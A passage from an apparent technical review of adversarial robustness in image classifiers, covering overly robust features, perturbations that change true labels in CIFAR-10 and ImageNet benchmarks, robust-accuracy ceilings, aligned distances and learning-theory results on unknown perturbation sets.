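That assumption is wrong in the task Tramèr and colleagues define. Each label is the sign of x₁, except that annotators mislabel 1% of examples regardless of the other features. Once x₁ is known, the other features add no information about the label, so no rule can be more accurate than "sign of x₁". Input noise below 0.5 also never changes that rule's answer. Tramèr and colleagues added the labelling errors to stop models from learning the oracle's rule, but the errors can't do this because a mislabelled example conflicts with x₁ as much as with the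 other features.

The claim does hold in the task that inspired Tramèr and Boneh's, which comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Both tasks have one strong feature and many weak ones. In the earlier task, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features together are right more than 99% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the examples where the strong feature is misleading, so it has to follow the weak features on the rest.

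Small L-infinity noise reverses the weak features here too, creating the same kind of conflict on the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. A classifier that follows the weak features in at least four out of five such conflicts is right on at most a fifth of these examples, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature is right.

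Tramèr and colleagues suggest in a footnote that making x₁ hard for certain kinds of classifier to learn could also repair their claim. For example, the class could depend on whether an odd or even number of inputs are positive, which no linear rule can detect. A linear classifier would then have to combine x₂ with the weak features. With d = 10,000, the best such combination is very slightly more accurate than x₂ alone, but noise of 0.07 reverses almost all its answers. The result for the overly robust rule needs no repair, because it requires only that x₂ is larger than x₁ and matches the class in the dataset.

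### Too fragile or too robust

The idea of an overly robust feature mirrors an earlier explanation of ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see, and that tiny changes can reverse. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst permitted change:

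$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful feature that fails the condition on the right is non-robust. To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target class for each training image. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as the target, then labelled it with that class. To people, the altered images look wrongly labelled. A new network trained on them still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance.

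In a harder version, the target class depended on the original class, so that, for example, all dogs were labeled "cat". The visible features now consistently matched the wrong label, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images so that only the features used by a robust network remained useful. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good robust accuracy.

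Later papers narrow this explanation but do not rule it out. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that do not exploit such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tries to separate these from the examples that do, partly by checking whether training on the altered images improves performance on the original test set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues for a stricter standard, counting a feature as useful only if it helps across different ways of training a network.

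Non-robust and overly robust features can both raise test accuracy even though people don't use them to identify the class. A non-robust feature changes when the true class does not, and an overly robust feature stays the same when the true class changes. The definition of robust usefulness does not exclude overly robust features, because it compares f(x + δ) with the label of the unaltered input. In the artificial task, the sign of x₂ has a robust usefulness of 0.96 at radius 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, so removing non-robust features from a dataset would leave x₂ in place.

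Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a mismatch between two measures of distance, one implied by the data and one used to limit the attacker. For two bell-shaped clouds of points, they prove that training against larger L2 attacks moves the model's learned measure away from the one implied by the data and towards L2 distance. If L2 distance conflicts with human judgement, such training can move the model further from human judgement.

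### Backgrounds in photographs

A similar effect occurs with photographs, even at radii too small for perturbations to change the true class. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. They compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on random backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than ordinary networks. Random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained at L2 radius 5 and by 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

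In their theory, the norm matters because an L2 attacker has a fixed budget to divide among the features. A model that also uses the background forces the attacker to spread that budget more thinly. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so the model gains nothing from making the attacker target more features. Under L-infinity, a spurious feature helps only if it is larger than the features that define the class. In the artificial task, the spurious feature x₂ is twice the size of x₁, so it helps.

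Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and green for the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the higher the network's accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The dataset is contrived, but the result shows that a clue people would ignore can raise measured robustness.

Adversarial perturbations can also reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that small L-infinity perturbations do this when the spurious feature matches the label only moderately often. When it almost always matches, they still help if the defining feature separates the classes more clearly. The experiments all use synthetic data with two features, so they show that the outcome depends on the dataset but can't predict it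 for photographs.

Large radii may have another drawback. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), training at a large radius tends to discard features that several classes share, because dropping them lowers the robust training loss.

### Training on rotated and shifted digits

One remedy in the artificial task is to randomise x₂ and the weak features in the training data, which requires knowing in advance that they do not define the class. The rule "sign of x₂" would then be right only half the time, and a model would have to learn x₁. For images, the usual method is data augmentation, which adds altered copies that are certain to keep their labels.

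Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST with radii from 0 to 0.4. During training, they applied ten random combinations of rotation and shift to each digit, ran 40 steps of PGD on every copy, and kept the most damaging result. At test time, they tried every rotation and shift on their list, with 100 steps of PGD each. Training at radii of 0.25 and above worked only if they started at 0.2 and raised the radius gradually.

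With augmentation, robust accuracy fell as the radius grew, which Tramèr and colleagues had expected. A shifted or tilted 3 can lie much closer to an 8 than any 3 in the original dataset does, so augmentation fills some of the gap between classes that had let models fit overlarge balls. The balls of different classes begin to overlap, which increases the measured error. A sharp drop in robust accuracy under harmless augmentation could therefore be a sign that the radius is too large, although a network that is too small or poorly trained would also produce a drop.

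The augmented networks also agreed with people more often on the digits that had changed class at radius 0.4, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an undefended network. One possible reason is that rotating or shifting a digit moves its ink without changing the amount much, so a feature such as the number of bright pixels remains just as predictive. Making strokes thicker or thinner would weaken that feature, but only someone who already suspected it would think to do so.

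## Do the standard image benchmarks include perturbations that change the label?

On MNIST, a researcher with an image editor could turn about a quarter of the digits into other digits without exceeding the usual radius of 0.3. The usual radii for photographs are much smaller, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the benchmarks rely on the assumption that changes this small never alter what a picture shows. This appears to be false for at least a few percent of the CIFAR-10 test images. For ImageNet, the published evidence comes from changes several times larger than the benchmark allows.

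### Early signs at larger radii

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues collected several hints that the digit results might extend to photographs. One is the cat that came to look like a shower curtain, from *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018). Co and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs with procedural noise, the formula-generated patterns that graphics artists use to imitate natural textures, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255. A network gave the original cat photograph a 71% probability of being a tabby cat. For the altered version, its top answer was "shower curtain", at 24%.

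This is weaker evidence than Tramèr and colleagues' description suggests, because Co and colleagues report how a network classified the picture and did not ask people what they saw. The network still assigned three cat classes a combined probability of 35%, more than it assigned to the curtain. Co and colleagues describe their limit on pixel changes as a stand-in for the requirement that the true class stays the same, so they evidently regarded the altered picture as a cat.

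A better hint comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who trained a CIFAR-10 network at radius 4/255 and then attacked it with changes of up to 0.125, or about 32/255. The attacked images often looked like members of another class, and blending one with its original in different proportions produced a smooth series of plausible pictures between the two classes. Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network produced only noisy copies of the original. They wrote that changes this large could actually change an image's class, though they relied on example pictures and did not test people. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that some defences were training at the radius used in these attacks by 2020.

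Sharif and colleagues did test people on thumbnails, and their accuracy fell to 36% at a perturbation radius of about 25/255. But all of these perturbations are three to four times larger than the benchmarks for the same datasets allow.

### A human check at the standard radius

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the standard CIFAR-10 radius. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy had stalled at about 71% when accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%. They first trained a stronger network, with 366 million parameters, on 500 million images, using one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones from image generators. Its accuracy was 93.68% on unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, the latter about three points above the previous best.

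AutoAttack caused errors on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team assigned each of these attacked images to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. They worked at their own pace over several days, so their mistakes were not due to haste.

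The published totals imply that people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average. GPT-4 got 44% right. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. One low-confidence answer was not enough, because it could be a lucky guess. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they clearly show an object of another class. The other invalid images are ambiguous and show no clear object.

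| Result under attack | Images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, image shows another class | about 284 | 2.8% |

The images in the last row have changed class, and the network's answers changed to match people's. The images are therefore not invariance adversarial examples for this network, but the benchmark counted its correct answers as errors.

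### What changes without the invalid images?

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. They also estimate people's accuracy on the attacked test set by assuming that people would classify all 7,371 other images correctly.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
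| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points and barely changes the difference between them. Invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors but do not explain why it does worse than people. The network still fails on 1,902 images whose class at least some labellers could recognise.

The estimate of 96.46% is also too high, because removing images based on the labellers' own mistakes was bound to improve their score. A fairer test would have one group filter the images and another classify those that remain.

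### How reliable are the counts?

There were only three labellers, all from the team. They knew the images had been attacked, which may have helped them see past the changes, but they also had reason to expect that some images would be unreadable. GPT-4's answers also affect the count, because an image is valid if it gets two correct labels, and GPT-4 can supply one of them. In a preliminary test, a prompt that warned GPT-4 about attacks improved its performance by about 5%, but the team used a simpler prompt.

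People also made mistakes on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. If they mean percentage points, people got about 11% of the unaltered images wrong, or roughly 300 of the 2,629. This isn't surprising, because these test images were the hardest for the network, which misclassifies 632 test images even without an attack.

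The attack therefore accounts for only about 6.6 percentage points of the estimated 9.5% human error rate, and some of the 727 invalid images may have been unclear before the attack. The most direct measure would count the images that people classified correctly before the attack and assigned to another class afterwards.

Other features of the study make the problem look smaller than it is. People would probably misread a few of the other 7,371 images even without perturbations, so the estimate of 90.46% for human accuracy is an upper bound. Some of the balls around those images may contain pictures of another class. If the network gave such a picture the original image's label, the picture would be an invariance adversarial example like those on MNIST. Bartoldson and colleagues did not look for such examples.

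AutoAttack's perturbations were also chosen to fool one network, and they changed people's answers only as a side effect. On MNIST, careful editing by hand changed the class of many more digits than an automated search did. A search designed to change what people see might likewise find many more label-changing perturbations on CIFAR-10.

If the labels are accurate, the CIFAR-10 ball contains another class for at least the 284 deceptive images. A classifier that always agreed with people could then score at most about 97% on this benchmark. If it also changed from the original label on every ambiguous image, its maximum would be about 93%.

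As on MNIST, these label changes occur even though the dataset's own images of different classes are much further apart than the radius.

### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated a ceiling without using human labels. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula for the loss on test images. This loss combines the penalties for mistakes on unaltered and attacked images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the formula is

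$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which they estimate at 0.48. They convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their experiments:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L .$$

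At a loss of 0.48, the accuracy is about 90%, very close to the human estimate of 90.46%.

The close match is partly a coincidence. A second formula, which fits the lowest-quality datasets better, gives an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 87%. With images of the same quality as those from one of the better generators, the limit is about 84%. These accuracies are also for an attack that usually gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

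Both methods suggest a ceiling below 100%, but the formula describes only one family of networks and one training method, so its plateau could reflect the limits of those networks and that method as well as invalid images. Nobody can check the plateau directly, because by the formula, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the paper's best network needed.

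The two numbers also refer to different attacks. The human estimate is based on images that fooled a network with 74% robust accuracy. An attack on a network with 90% robust accuracy would produce different images, and more of them would probably mislead people.

### Why do attacks on robust networks change more labels?

The ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph contains the same images whichever network is under attack. But an attack searches only a tiny part of the ball, and the network's gradients determine which part.

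In the earlier two-dimensional task, for example, the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the attacker starts at (0.3, 0) and may move up to 0.35 in L2 distance. Suppose an ordinary network computes the first coordinate plus 100 times the second. The attack moves almost entirely along the second coordinate and stops near (0.3, −0.35). The network now outputs a negative value, although the true label is still positive.

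Now suppose a robust network uses only the first coordinate. An attack can change its answer only by lowering that coordinate, so it moves the input to (−0.05, 0), where the true label is negative. Both points were already in the ball. The robust network classifies the point the attack found correctly, but the standard score records an error in both cases.

Image networks behave similarly. Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels most affect a network's loss. In robust networks these pixels follow edges and other visible features, while in ordinary networks they look like noise. To fool a robust network, an attack therefore has to change features that people also use.

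Gaziv and colleagues tested people on images made by attacking four versions of one network, an ordinary one and three adversarially trained at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. Attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Attacks on the network trained at radius 3 disrupted them most. Attacks on the one trained at radius 10 were somewhat less effective for changes of the same size, so training at a larger radius doesn't always produce images that mislead people more.

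Nearly all of a weak network's errors on a leaderboard are real mistakes on images that people still recognise. As networks classify images more like people do, a growing share of their recorded errors may come from images that the perturbation has moved into another class or made unrecognisable.

The same thing can happen during training, which uses a shorter attack in the same ball. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like something between a horse and a dog after such an attack. Its training label would still have been "horse". This single example does not show how common the problem is.

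### Larger photographs

Gaziv and colleagues' main result was that L2 changes of size 30 led people to pick the researchers' target animal category 60% of the time. Their controls make brief viewing or a lucky choice of photographs an unlikely explanation. The disruption was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The researchers also mixed in simple triangles and circles to estimate how often each participant answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

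In another control, they mixed each photograph with a real picture of the target category and limited the change to the same size. This had no effect on people, so the result depends on which pixels change and how. The method also worked on photographs from other sources. People chose the target category 51% of the time for new pictures of the same animals and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet.

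The size of these changes matters for the benchmark question. A change of 30 is ten times the radius at which the most effective network was trained. It is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 20/255, while the usual ImageNet ball allows 4/255. The largest L2 change possible in that ball is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 6.1 ,$$

since each photograph has 150,528 colour values. With the most effective network as a guide, people chose the target category more than 10% of the time only once the change reached a size of about 9.

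The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the standard ImageNet ball often contains another class, but it doesn't rule this out. Gaziv and colleagues stress that their networks are imperfect models of human vision, and that people typically needed about twice as large a change as a robust network did. A better model might yield smaller changes that still alter how people classify an image. Their nine animal categories are also easier to tell apart than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, some of which differ only in small details. Running a study like Bartoldson and colleagues' at radius 4/255 would test this more directly.

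### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun's Bayes-error argument gives a ceiling without using attacks or human judges. Suppose, for example, that one class is spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2. The label of every point is certain, so a classifier with its border at 1 makes no mistakes.

Suppose the classifier must give the same answer everywhere within 0.1 of each point. Points between 0.9 and 1.1 have both classes within that distance, so the classifier cannot be robust at any of them. These points make up a tenth of the data, which limits robust accuracy to 90%. Moving the border only moves the region where the classifier fails.

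The blurring of classes described earlier can be written as a formula. If pₖ(x) is the density of class k at x, and v is a uniform density over the perturbation ball, the blurred density is

$$q_k(x) = \int p_k(x - t)\, v(t)\, dt .$$

Zhang and Sun prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, it raises the error from 8.54% to 9.24%. They calculate an upper bound of 85.72% on certified accuracy for this dataset, and the network they trained reached 84.24%, so the calculation is quite accurate when the densities are known.

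For photographs, they estimate the densities by placing a small, smooth bump around each image and adding the bumps up. This method is rough because each image has 3,072 colour values and the dataset has a limited number of images. If the bumps are too wide, the classes appear to overlap more than they do.

There is good reason to doubt their CIFAR-10 ceiling of 67.49% at a radius of 2/255. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and a network that is robust on an image at 8/255 is also robust on it at 2/255. This does not strictly disprove the ceiling, because an attack can miss errors. But for the ceiling to hold, AutoAttack would have to be missing errors within the 2/255 ball on more than 6% of the test set.

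The argument still holds, because robust accuracy must have some ceiling wherever classes are close enough for perturbations to reach from one to another. Zhang and Sun note that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, more than a third of the images did not receive a single fixed label. The study of attacked images gives a better idea of how low the ceiling is, because people judged actual images from inside the perturbation ball.

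### Do the 2024 numbers apply to newer networks?

The standard test has stayed the same. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 robustness with AutoAttack at 8/255 and required the original label everywhere in the ball. They also wrote that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. This is a fair description of ordinary networks, but Bartoldson and colleagues found many perturbations that fooled both a robust network and people.

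The deceptive images from 2024 are still inside the standard ball, so they limit the score of any later network that agrees with people. The figures of 73.71% and 79.49% apply to only one network. If a later network scored 80% and its errors included the same 727 images, invalid images would make up 36% of its errors instead of 28%. The real share could be higher or lower, because attacking a new network produces new images, which people would have to label.

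For the same reason, the list of 727 images cannot permanently correct the benchmark. An attack on another network may leave some of those images readable and make other images unreadable. Keeping the list up to date would require human judges for every new network, which norm balls were meant to avoid. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images, but such attacks would need an automatic way to tell whether an image still shows its original class.

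## Why is a correct distance as hard to build as a correct classifier?

An automatic test of whether an altered image still shows its original class would fix the benchmarks. But anyone with such a test and one labelled picture of each class could also label new pictures by comparison. Tramèr and colleagues formalize this in the lemma mentioned earlier, showing that an aligned distance, which puts every input closer to all members of its own class than to anything outside it, is as hard to build as a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

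### Building each from the other

Given an aligned distance, three steps produce a perfect classifier:

1. Store one labelled example of each class.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to every stored example.
3. Answer with the label of the nearest one.

Suppose the new input is a 5. Exactly one stored example is also a 5, and alignment guarantees that the new input is closer to that example than to any other. The nearest example therefore has the right label, and the same argument works for every other class.

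Conversely, a classifier that is always right can be used to build an aligned distance. The distance between two inputs is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Every input is then at distance 0 from its own class and at distance 1 from all the others.

Suppose the stored examples are a 3, a 5 and an 8. Someone makes the new image by changing 20 pixels in the stored 3, which turns it into a 5. The other distances in the table are made up.

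| Distance from the new image | To the 3 | To the 5 | To the 8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels that differ | 20 | 110 | 95 | 3 (wrong) |
| An aligned distance | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5 |
| The distance built from a perfect classifier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

"As hard as" means only that anyone who has either the correct distance or the correct classifier can easily build the other. It does not bound computing time, and both can be easy to build. For example, if the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, the classifier is easy to write down, and therefore so is the distance. For photographs, the lemma implies that nobody can make classification easy by first finding an aligned distance in some simpler way, because finding that distance already solves the classification task.

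The lemma covers only perfect distances and perfect classifiers, but the same constructions work approximately for imperfect ones. If a classifier is right on 99% of inputs, the distance built from it is right for at least 98% of random pairs. In the other direction, if there are ten classes and each of the nine comparisons with a wrong class fails for 1% of inputs, the nearest example has the wrong label for at most 9% of inputs. These averages offer little protection against an attacker, who can look for the inputs where the distance fails.

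### Human similarity is not aligned either

Alignment is a much stronger condition than agreement with human judgements of similarity. Most people would probably say that a 3 retouched into a 5 with a few strokes looks more like the original than another person's 3 does. Yet people almost always agree on how to read ordinary digits, so good classification doesn't require an aligned sense of similarity. The lemma therefore doesn't imply that a distance matching human similarity judgements is hard to build. But such a distance would be misaligned, and a ball wide enough to include the other person's 3 would also include the 5.

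An aligned distance is also specific to a task. For example, if the task is to name the digit in a picture, a red 3 must be closer to a blue 3 than to a red 5, but if the task is to name the colour, it must be closer to the red 5. No distance can meet both requirements, so no single distance can be aligned with every task.

Building a correct distance is also difficult because the oracle can give an image no label. If the classifier has to recognise such images too, it needs a stored example of one. Alignment would then require a picture of a shoe and a square of television static to be closer to each other than either is to any digit.

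### Sets that cover part of a class

Robust training needs only a set around each training example in which the true label stays the same, which is a weaker requirement than an aligned distance. A set containing only the example itself meets this requirement, but training on it is ordinary training. The useful question is how much larger the sets can become before finding them amounts to solving the task.

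Suppose we have labelled examples, a label-preserving set around each one, and a way to check whether an input belongs to a set. We can then classify without any training. If a new input lies in some example's set, we give it that example's label, and otherwise we decline to answer. This rule never gives a wrong label. If the sets cover 60% of the inputs it receives, it labels those and declines the rest, and if they cover all of them, it is a perfect classifier. Knowing label-preserving sets that cover more inputs therefore means already knowing the correct labels of more inputs.

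In the earlier two-dimensional task, suppose there are labelled examples at (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), each surrounded by a rectangle that allows changes of up to 0.25 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. Giving every point in a rectangle its example's label classifies a large region correctly, but only because whoever drew the rectangles knew that the second coordinate is irrelevant. The rectangles still leave a gap between −0.05 and 0.05 in the first coordinate, and closing it requires knowing exactly where the class border lies.

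Drawing a ball of radius 1/255 around each MNIST training digit requires almost no knowledge of digits, but the balls cover practically no new handwriting. Norm balls are easy to define because they contain so little information about the task. As the radius grows, it takes more knowledge to tell whether every image in the ball still has the same label.

The same circularity appears when researchers try to define the right radius for each input. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes that a model should be constant in the largest ball around x where the most accurate possible classifier is constant. That classifier then has no extra robust error, so the definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. But the loss based on this definition depends on the most accurate classifier, which is unknown, so researchers can't straightforwardly estimate the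 loss from data, and the paper proposes a substitute.

The imperceptible set avoids most of this problem. Researchers can estimate it by showing people two pictures and asking whether they see a difference, without mentioning digits, animals or any other classes. The same measurements work for naming both digits and colours, because a change that nobody can see rarely alters the answer to any question about what a picture shows. However, the set offers weaker protection because it excludes visible but harmless changes, such as tilting a photograph or drawing a moustache on a cat. Knowing that these changes are harmless requires knowing the task.

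Even the set of imperceptible changes fails at class borders. A 3 can fade into an 8 through hundreds of images, each indistinguishable from the one before. The true label must change somewhere, but a model that kept its answer across every step would give both digits the same label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau et al., 2019) states more generally that if the balls around the data form one connected region, only a constant classifier can keep each point's label the same throughout its ball.

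### Which label counts at the perturbed point?

These failures come from requiring the original label at the perturbed point. A definition could instead require the true label there, even if it differs from the original. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare the model's answer with. As before, x is the original input, x* the perturbed one, f the model and O the oracle.

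| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | none |
| Original label | f(x*) ≠ O(x) | corrupted instance, constant in the ball |
| True label | f(x*) ≠ O(x*) | error region, exact in the ball |

Robust error, the usual score, compares the model's prediction with the original input's label. The original-label and true-label definitions are equivalent when every input in the perturbation set keeps its true label, and all three definitions are equivalent if the model is also right about the original input. Outside those conditions, only the true-label definition guarantees that a perfect classifier has no robust error.

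The difference can be extreme. Suppose each input is three bits, with all eight combinations equally likely, and the true label is whether the number of ones is odd or even. This is a small case of the parity functions that Gourdeau and colleagues use as an example. Flipping any bit changes the true label. If the attacker may flip one bit, two simple rules score as follows.

| Rule | Ordinary error | Robust error, original label | Robust error, true label |
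|---|---|---|---|
| Count the ones correctly | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answer "even" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Under the original-label definition, a rule that ignores its input beats the correct one.

The usual definitions can also overstate a learned rule's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 40. On a random input, an attacker has to flip about 20 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer. But 6 flips are always enough to reach an input where the two rules disagree. The attacker can change the correct answer while the learned rule's answer stays the same, as with the redrawn digits.

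Diochnos and colleagues recommend the true-label definition as the default, and treat the others as possible approximations when true labels at perturbed points are unavailable. This seems the right way to read robust error, because it estimates true-label error well only when the perturbation set preserves labels.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that, in practice, researchers typically can't measure true-label error because perturbed inputs have no labels. More ordinary data may not help. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the true label is either the first or the second bit of the input, but the two bits are always equal in the data. Both rules fit every example, however many there are. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, so any answer is wrong under one of them. Under at least one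 of the rules, the learner's robust error is therefore at least 50%, although its ordinary error can be zero.

MNIST may have the same problem on a larger scale, if an overly robust feature agrees with the digit's shape throughout the dataset.

Collecting labels for altered images may not solve this problem. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that can query whether its model matches the true labels everywhere within some radius of a training example, and receives a counterexample if it does not. The paper proves that if this radius is even slightly smaller than the attacker's, learning can be impossible however many queries the learner makes.

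Suppose the only training input is 000, and the true rule is either "the first two bits are 1" or "all three bits are 1". Every input within one flip of 000 is labeled "no" under both rules, so a learner that can only ask for labels within radius 1 cannot tell which rule is true. An attacker with two flips can reach 110, where the rules disagree. Several families of rules become learnable when the learner can ask for labels as far away as the attacker can move. The impossibility result allows for the worst possible data, so it may be too pessimistic about photographs. But it means that human labels collected at a small radius are not enough to determine the labels at a larger one.

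### Learning when nobody can write down the set

Researchers may want robustness to a set that they can describe only in words, such as "images that people cannot tell apart". Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study what a learner can do without an explicit description of the set. In their main setting, the learner has ordinary labelled examples and access to a perfect attacker. Given a model and an example, the attacker either confirms that the model predicts the example's label for every member of the hidden set or returns a member for which it predicts a different label.

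Their simplest algorithm resembles adversarial training. It runs the attacker on each training example, adds every mistake the attacker finds to the training data under the original label, and updates the model. It repeats this until the attacker finds no mistakes in a full pass.

Whether the process ends depends on how many mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, a number called the Littlestone dimension. Suppose the models are cut-offs on a line, with 1,024 possible positions. A learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining range halves the range with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If the cut-off can be any real number, the range can be halved forever and the dimension is infinite. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class of models is learnable with a perfect attacker, whatever the hidden set, if and only if this dimension is finite. Cut-offs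 on a continuous line fail this condition, even though finding one is among the easiest tasks in ordinary learning.

Unlimited ordinary data cannot replace queries to the attacker, because unaltered examples do not contain the missing information about the hidden set. In the example with 1,024 cut-offs, some hidden sets require about five queries even if the learner knows the exact distribution of unaltered inputs.

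The situation is very different when the learner knows the set. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning then needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. If some model in the class is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed to reach a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is of the order of

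$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For cut-offs that always put "yes" on the same side, d is 1. The bound does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation set.

This result concerns the amount of data needed, not computing time. The algorithm trains many models on random parts of the data and combines their votes. It assumes that each training run finds the lowest possible robust error, which nobody can guarantee for large neural networks. The theorem also uses the original labels, so if the known perturbation set is too large, the learner can become very good at predicting labels that are no longer correct for the perturbed inputs.

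When the perturbation set is unknown, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) greatly reduces the number of queries needed. An earlier algorithm that needed relatively few examples could require a number of queries exponential in the VC dimension and a related measure. The new bound is polynomial in both, although it still grows with the Littlestone dimension.

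Someone still has to know what preserves the label, because whoever programs a perfect attacker has to specify the perturbation set inside it, as Montasser and colleagues acknowledge. Real attacks such as PGD also miss errors. For an imperfect attacker that doesn't adapt, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee low error only against future attacks by that same attacker. If the learner instead watches a live attacker and updates after each successful attack, the Littlestone dimension limits the total number of successful attacks, provided that some model in the class is fully robust. In the example with 1,024 cut-offs, the limit is ten.

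The attacker's mistakes can also put wrong labels in the training data. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the model may be right when it gives a returned input a different label from the original. If the hidden set contains a 3 that someone has redrawn as a 5, and the model correctly classifies it as a 5, the attacker reports an error and the algorithm adds the image to the training data as a 3. Preventing this requires an attacker with access to the true label of every image it returns.

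Partial knowledge of the perturbation set can help. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) study learners that know only that the real set is on a given list. They show that such learners, if they can query a perfect attacker, can succeed on some classes of models with infinite Littlestone dimension. They also find classes that a learner can handle without knowing the set or making any queries, but only if the model may decline to answer.

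## Can a learned perceptual distance replace the norm ball?

Researchers who can't write down the set of harmless changes can try to approximate it with a distance learned from data. An aligned distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so they settle for one that tracks how different two images look.

### How LPIPS compares images

The best-known distance of this kind is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal values. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions with a list of values at each one. Every value in the list belongs to a channel, which responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. LPIPS first rescales the list at each position to length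 1. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) then gives the distance, in slightly different notation, as

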